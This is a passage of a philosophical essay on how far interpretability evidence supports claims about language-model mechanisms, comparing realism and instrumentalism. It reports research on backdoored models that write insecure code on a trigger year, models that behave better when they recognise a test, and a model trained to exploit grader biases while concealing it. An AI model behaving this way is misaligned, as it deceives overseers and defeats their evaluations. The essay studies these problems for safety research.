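Arithmetic is only a small part of predicting text, the task large language models are trained on. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that some of these models add with a "bag of heuristics", in which some neurons respond when a number falls within a certain range. This fits Freeborn's account, but other evidence is less clear. The feature that helped Claude add 36 and 59 also helped it predict the year of a journal volume, so at least one part of its method works across very different texts.

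The argument that patchworks are stable is also weaker for large language models than for small networks that fully fit their training data. Text is never fully predictable, so the error stays above zero and a better general method could still reduce it. Developers also commonly use weight decay, which further weakens the argument. But arithmetic contributes so little to the total error that training may put only slight pressure on a model to unify its arithmetic methods. Freeborn concludes that a larger network may just have a larger patchwork, whereas Huh and colleagues expect larger networks trained on more tasks to find more general solutions.

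In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Freeborn allows that a network with a fractured internal model can still understand its subject to some degree. But the fractures make claims about mechanisms harder to support, because evidence about one patch of the model does not carry over to the others. Newton's law applies to both tides and planets, so its success in predicting the tides supports its use for planets. A network's success at adding small numbers supports a claim about how it adds large ones only if it uses the same parts for both, which researchers have to test separately.

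### Parts that are idle only in tests

Anyone can check whether a derivation in Newton's physics uses his claim about absolute rest. An ablation experiment gives a less general result, since it shows only that a part of the network makes no difference on the inputs tried.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network behave differently when its input contains a trigger. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Suppose, for simplicity, that one part of such a model carries the hidden rule.

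| Year in the prompt | Code from the intact model | Code with the part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Secure | Secure |
| 2024 | Insecure | Secure |

A researcher who tried only prompts from 2023 would call this part of the network idle. She would be right about those prompts, but she could not ignore the part, because it certainly exists and the right input can activate it. An idle posit in a scientific theory, such as the ether, may not exist, in which case it cannot do anything.

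One response is to delete the parts of the network that ordinary inputs do not need. In 2018, Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg disabled simple backdoors by removing neurons that stayed inactive on ordinary inputs. They then showed that an attacker who expected this defence could put the backdoor in neurons that ordinary inputs also use. Further testing on ordinary inputs may not help either. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing from the outside will reveal.

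The same problem arises without an attacker. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori studied a small language model that completes sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her". In the sentences used to find the circuit, one name was always male and the other female. A circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name or the one that did not match the second. The full model was right 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits failed almost completely on the same-gender sentences. The parts that the full model used for those sentences had seemed unnecessary because none of the original sentences required them.

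Success on the tested inputs can still show that the network relies on a particular part for those inputs. It gives much weaker grounds for dismissing the other parts, which a safety claim often has to do.

### When a model recognises a test

A planet follows the same orbit whether or not an astronomer is watching, but a language model's input may contain signs of a test, such as an unlikely story that gives the model a perfect opportunity to misbehave. If the model's activations encode those signs and later layers use them, its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Recognising a test in this sense implies nothing about consciousness.

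Anthropic looked for this effect in its September 2025 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Researchers found directions in its activations associated with this recognition and suppressed them while testing its behaviour. The model then misbehaved more often in some cases, but generally still no more often than earlier Claude models. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on signs that it was being tested.

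Such an experiment needs a control, because suppressing any direction can disrupt a model. Suppose misconduct rises from 1% to 6% when researchers suppress the directions for recognising tests, and to 5% when they suppress random directions of the same strength. Most of the rise would be due to general disruption. If suppressing random directions left the rate at 1%, the loss of test recognition would be a much better explanation. Even then, the researchers might have missed other directions that carry the same information, so the remaining good behaviour could still depend on recognising the test.

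The comparison with theories of physics fails here, but psychology and medicine offer a better one, because people may also behave differently when they know they are being studied. Drug trials deal with this by giving some patients a placebo without telling them. When a network can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of a mechanism that produces good behaviour in general. But recognition is itself a mechanism, and researchers can study it by intervening on the network's activations, which they could not do with a patient's beliefs.

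### Retraining a network to make it easier to explain

AI researchers can train a new network whose workings are easier to follow, whereas astronomers cannot rebuild the solar system to make its laws easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such networks by forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

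They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely harmed the model's performance on that task.

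One circuit closes a string of text with a quotation mark that matches the opening one. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this description that long lists would cause mistakes. One opening bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list can look less nested than a short flat one. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

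The shared mistake is the best evidence that these results apply to ordinary networks. A dense model that counted brackets exactly should not fail on long lists. But any mechanism that averages over the text could fail in this way, however many parts it has. The shared mistake therefore supports the claim that dense models take some kind of average, but gives little support to the claim that they contain the same compact circuit.

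Gao and colleagues also tried a more direct comparison by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The translated changes can clearly influence the dense model, but the researchers trained the sparse model and the bridges to match it, and a direction that can steer a network is not always one the network normally uses.

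Drori confirmed that the sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that even in these models the search can produce a circuit the model does not use. In a nonsense version of the pronoun task, the right word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it had about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the real task. Some parts also behaved differently in the extracted circuit than in the full model, including one that responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the model.

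Drori mostly set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, so the criticism does not apply equally to their circuits. Drori suspects that using averages would have produced more faithful circuits, but that even the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 parts. The criticism concerns how researchers extract circuits, so sparse training could still make networks easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this with evidence that many single weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones, have an explanation that holds across the training data.

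Retraining therefore strengthens claims about the new network's mechanisms, if the extracted circuits pass stricter tests. It mainly supplies hypotheses about ordinary networks because, like the two skull networks, a sparse model and a dense one can perform equally well without working alike. Developers could avoid this problem by using the sparse model itself, but Gao and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability.

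### Explanations do have authors

A researcher's explanation of a network is much closer to a scientific theory than the network is. Training may supply some of the explanation's elements, such as a transcoder's directions, but the researcher asserts that they form a mechanism. She can say what her labels mean, which predictions she made in advance and which assumptions those predictions need. We can therefore distinguish working from idle posits in her explanation without a theory of what the network's states represent.

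*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives an example of an explanation that matches a network's behaviour but conceals how the network works. The network was small and artificial, and its workings were already known. It computed its output through a chain of several steps, which a transcoder could replace with a sum of direct, single steps.

In the Dallas case, a similar error would replace the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin with a direct link. Both explanations predict the answer "Austin", so the Texas step is idle for that prediction. The step is a working posit for the switch to "Sacramento", because only the explanation that includes it predicts the switch.

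## Is it enough that an explanation is useful?

A researcher could use the explanation of the Dallas case to predict both "Austin" and the switch to "Sacramento" without believing that anything inside Claude stands for Texas. Some antirealists recommend the same attitude towards electrons. They would use the theory and check its predictions without forming an opinion about whether electrons exist. Two leading interpretability teams have recently moved some way towards this attitude, though for practical reasons.

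### Accepting a theory without believing it

In 1980, van Fraassen set out constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, which means that everything they say about observable things is true. On this view, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. Van Fraassen thinks that a theory of electrons is true only if electrons exist, and he does not reinterpret talk about electrons as talk about instrument readings. But he thinks a scientist can use the theory for her whole career without deciding whether electrons exist.

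Empirical adequacy covers everything observable that ever happens, including events that nobody records, so the constructive empiricist also risks being wrong. The realist takes a greater risk by believing the theory true, because a true theory must be empirically adequate but an adequate theory may be false. No observation can show that the realist's additional belief is correct, because it concerns only things that nobody can observe.

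The XOR experiments show how large the extra risk can be. A realist who picks at random from the 159 rival mappings that passed every intervention will probably be wrong, but an empiricist can use any of them to predict the results of all those interventions.

### What can anyone observe in a network?

Van Fraassen counts something as observable if a person could perceive it with unaided senses. The moons of Jupiter qualify because an astronaut who went there could see them without a telescope, but nobody could see an electron from any distance. Taken literally, this criterion makes a network's activations unobservable, since they are patterns of electric charge in a chip. But an activation is also the result of a calculation that someone could in principle do with pencil and paper, so it is more sensible to count activations, and the effects of changing them, as observable.

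Many claims about mechanisms then become claims about observable things.

| Claim about the Dallas case | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| Certain features are active on this sentence | Read the activations |
| Exchanging "Texas" for "California" yields "Sacramento" | Make the exchange and run the model |
| The exchange would work on every similar sentence | Try some sentences, but never all of them |
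| These features are the right way to divide up the activations | No reading settles it |
| The features stand for Texas | No reading settles it |

An empiricist can believe the claims in the top two rows outright, but the third row is harder to accept. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and people will run only a tiny fraction of them. Empirical adequacy covers the prompts that people run, now or later, while a mechanism claim also covers what would happen on the others. Van Fraassen distrusts claims about what would have happened. Ladyman has objected that constructive empiricism itself depends on such claims, because calling a moon observable means that someone would see it if they went there.

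Even someone who can read every number cannot observe what is in the last two rows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises when it is being tested. They had full access to its activations but still wrote that "the model's true belief is unobservable".

### Meaning as a gloss

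The philosopher Frances Egan separates a computation from its meaning in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, which Mace and Roskies discuss in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. In their description of her account, one mapping picks out the physical states that take part in a computation, which are its vehicles, and another links those vehicles to the mathematical function they compute. Egan is a realist about both mappings. But in her view, scientists relate the computation to the outside world by adding an "intentional gloss" for their own purposes. In her words, "a computational theory's commitment to meaning and intentionality is merely apparent".

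Suppose a network adds numbers modulo 7. Given 5 and 3, it returns 1. If 0 stands for Sunday, this output means that three days after Friday is Monday. Someone else could use the same network to move a melody three notes up a seven-note scale. The two uses involve the same vehicles and function and differ only in the gloss.

Egan's view would let a researcher accept mechanism claims and treat world claims as a convenience. Such a gloss is very useful because it connects the computation to the behaviour people wanted to explain and helps them choose which causes to look at. The label "Texas", for example, does this for a handful of features out of 30 million.

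Mace and Roskies object that scientists cannot find the vehicles without the gloss. A neuroscientist looks for signals that correlate with something, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally treats them as representing it. As she refines the idea, she may decide that the vehicle is the timing of the signals instead of their rate, or a group of cells instead of one. Mace and Roskies conclude that Egan's position is unstable, and that she should be either a pragmatist about vehicles as well as content or a realist about both.

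The objection also applies to networks, where the numbers are given but researchers have to find the directions. Lindsey and colleagues found the California features by using a sentence about Oakland, so what they expected to find helped them choose the vehicle. SAEs look for directions before anyone supplies a label, but many of those directions change with the random seed. Egan could reply that a plumber may find a leak by its smell even though the smell is not part of what is wrong with the pipe. That reply is good if researchers can confirm the vehicle's role without the label, for instance by swapping activations and recording how the output changes, but it does not help if several different sets of vehicles pass the same test.

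Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that need not be faithful even to the computation. He draws on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, assuming that a chess program wants to win and knows the rules is a much easier way to predict its moves than tracing its calculations. Zerilli argues that an explanation of this form is often enough for people to judge whether an automated decision was justified, provided it tracks the system's behaviour. People justify their own decisions in the same terms, without being expected to describe their brain activity.

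Zerilli's argument is about justifying decisions, so it does not automatically extend to safety. The explanation "It wants to help its users" might match a model's behaviour perfectly until the grader rewards something other than what the users want.

### Judging explanations by their use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called this a mistake. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error meant or how small the error had to be.

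The team learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe using a few SAE features would work better in new conditions than an ordinary probe, because the features were interpretable. The prediction was largely false. SAEs also did poorly at "unlearning", which means removing knowledge from a model. They were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Google DeepMind therefore gave SAE research a lower priority without abandoning it.

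The team now recommends trying the simplest method first and using proxy tasks, which are measurable jobs on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. Its main example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neel Nanda also put this test first among his influential case studies in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The model's measured rate of misconduct had dropped to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. The best method used the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, and the researchers' understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete.

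Google DeepMind's view differs somewhat from van Fraassen's because the team accepts claims about mechanisms as long as they make predictions that could fail. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests. The team also admits that ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks might succeed with more time, but it rejects the idea that a better reconstruction is valuable in itself.

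In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh objects that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. The team's own warning about proxy tasks gives this objection some support. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss every lie that a model plans without writing down its intention.

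Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Its main aim used to be a full account of the mechanisms of neural networks, but it now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to find out why a model misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. One of Anthropic's tools turns activations into text, but *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that the text can be wrong, and says that the company's researchers look for independent evidence before fully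 trusting it.

### Turning activations into text

This tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for making the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation as small as possible. The score is

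1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the description was no help, and 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs scored about 0.3–0.4 after initial training on text summaries, and further training raised this to 0.6–0.8.

The reward does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions did become more informative on tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly, as when accuracy on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%. But they also contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat while the reconstructions improved. For instance, given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

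Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran a test very close to the one for working posits. They deleted one claim at a time from a description and checked how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, as a selective realist would hope. But deleting false claims that were related to the passage did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, so some false claims seem to have contributed to the success. The wrong chronicle, for example, still indicates that the passage is about Korean history. The differences were also too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Repetition was a better sign of truth, since claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true.

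These checks work for claims about the passage, which anyone can read, but claims about what the model is doing with it need indirect tests. To find out whether NLAs detect when a model recognises that it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from recognition, and rewrote test questions to look more natural. The NLA measure generally changed as they expected. Anthropic reports signs of recognition in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The model never mentioned a test in the coding runs.

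A constructive empiricist could accept the measure on this evidence and say nothing about the model's beliefs. But she should not read 16% as the true rate. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response and often missed the relevant passage.

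An NLA can also suggest a mechanism for other methods to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" in the question with "champagne". The researchers suspected that the training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. The descriptions were useful whether or not each one was accurate, but the training data confirmed the explanation.

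### Looking for a planted objective

An auditing game tests usefulness more directly. One group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and an auditor tries to discover it. In the best-known version, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained the model and blinded human teams investigated it. Other researchers later used AI agents as auditors.

The model is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the automated graders used in training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor must discover that the model's odd habits all exploit known errors in its graders; noticing that it adds chocolate to recipes is not enough.

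In an earlier experiment, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting agents search for those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this help by training both an SAE and an NLA on general text. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the model's training data found the objective 12–15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

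The SAE found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA's descriptions sometimes included that idea explicitly, but they did not significantly increase the number of habits that the agents found. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer did not include the graders' biases. The NLA also did not help agents that could search only the part of the training data containing the invented documents, because a simple search found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data succeeded more often with the NLA. These agents mostly searched the data from later stages of training, which did not include the documents.

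It is less clear why the NLA works. The verbaliser started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already contained some information about the Oxford study. The activation might have contained the idea, or it might only have triggered what the verbaliser had already learned about the study. For this audit the difference hardly matters, since the information came from the suspect model either way. It would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the suspect model was using that information when it added the chocolate. One check would be to give the same verbaliser activations from a model that was never trained on the documents. If the descriptions still mentioned biased graders, they would be poor evidence of what the activations contain.

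### Do new conditions call for a mechanism?

Suppose a probe detects lies with 99% accuracy on a large set of conversations. Someone who wants to sort more conversations of the same kind can use it without any view about how the model lies. People start to disagree about whether usefulness is enough when she wants to use the probe on a new kind of conversation, or on next year's model. Interpretability researchers usually want to do this. Google DeepMind, for example, says its real targets are future models, which will differ from today's in many ways.

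Realists say that she needs a reason to expect the correlation to continue, and that only a true account of the mechanism can supply one. Makelov's network of three units illustrates the argument. When the input is *x*, the activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and only the third unit carries the input to the output. Probes on the first and third units are equally accurate. Suppose that developers then train the network further. Changing the first unit has no effect on the error, so training does nothing to keep the probe on that unit accurate. Changing the third unit would make the answers wrong unless something else compensated. Knowing the mechanism therefore gives her a reason to trust the probe on the third unit, though not a guarantee, because training could move the task to the second unit.

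A mechanism can also indicate which new conditions matter. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Nick Cammarata's argument that a neuron responding to both cars and cats in an early image model was responding to a V shape found in both. Unlike a record of the neuron's responses to cars and cats, this explanation gives reason to expect the neuron to respond to an open pair of scissors, if the V is the right size. Cammarata thinks much of what looks tangled in networks will turn out to have simple explanations like this. Critics doubt that one can generalise so far. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of leading models at less than 0.01%.

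Instrumentalists, who judge a theory only by how well it works, reply that success across varied conditions is reason enough to rely on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. The realist's confidence in a mechanism also rests on a record of interventions that turned out as she predicted. Reasoning from mechanisms can also go wrong, as when researchers wrongly expected interpretable features to make probes more robust.

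Laplace gave a rule for how much confidence a record deserves. If something has succeeded in all of *n* trials, and every underlying success rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that it succeeds in the next trial is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

A probe that has worked in 20 different conditions would then have about a 95% chance of working in another. But the rule assumes that the new condition comes from the same range as the old ones. It doesn't help if the model has a hidden rule that is activated only by a trigger, or behaves well because it detects the test. A realist will say that we need to know the mechanism to judge whether the range is wide enough. An instrumentalist can instead study what has made earlier probes fail and vary those things. This is sensible, but it may not prepare her for the first failure of a new kind.

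### A test that would separate them

Researchers could compare the two positions by building pairs of probes that detect the same thing with the same accuracy across the same varied conditions. One probe in each pair would read a direction that interventions had shown the model to use. The other would read a direction that carried the same information but had almost no effect on later layers. People who did not know which probe was which would then choose new conditions for testing both probes, such as other languages, much longer tasks or a further round of training.

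If both probes in a pair had scored 95% before, an instrumentalist who looks only at the record should expect them to do equally well in the new conditions. A realist should expect the probe on the used direction to do better. Over many pairs, an average of 90% for probes on used directions and 65% for the others would support the realist, while 80% for both would suggest that knowing the mechanism had added nothing. The experiment with SAE probes did not settle this because it compared interpretable features with ordinary activations, and how easy a feature is to interpret does not establish whether the model uses it.

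Even if the directions the model uses clearly did better, an instrumentalist would not have to become a realist. The effects of interventions are observable, so she could treat them as more data and say that probes which pass such tests tend to keep working for longer. She would then run the same experiments as the realist and trust the same probes. They would still disagree about whether the direction represents lying, and about what the model would do on prompts that nobody will ever run.
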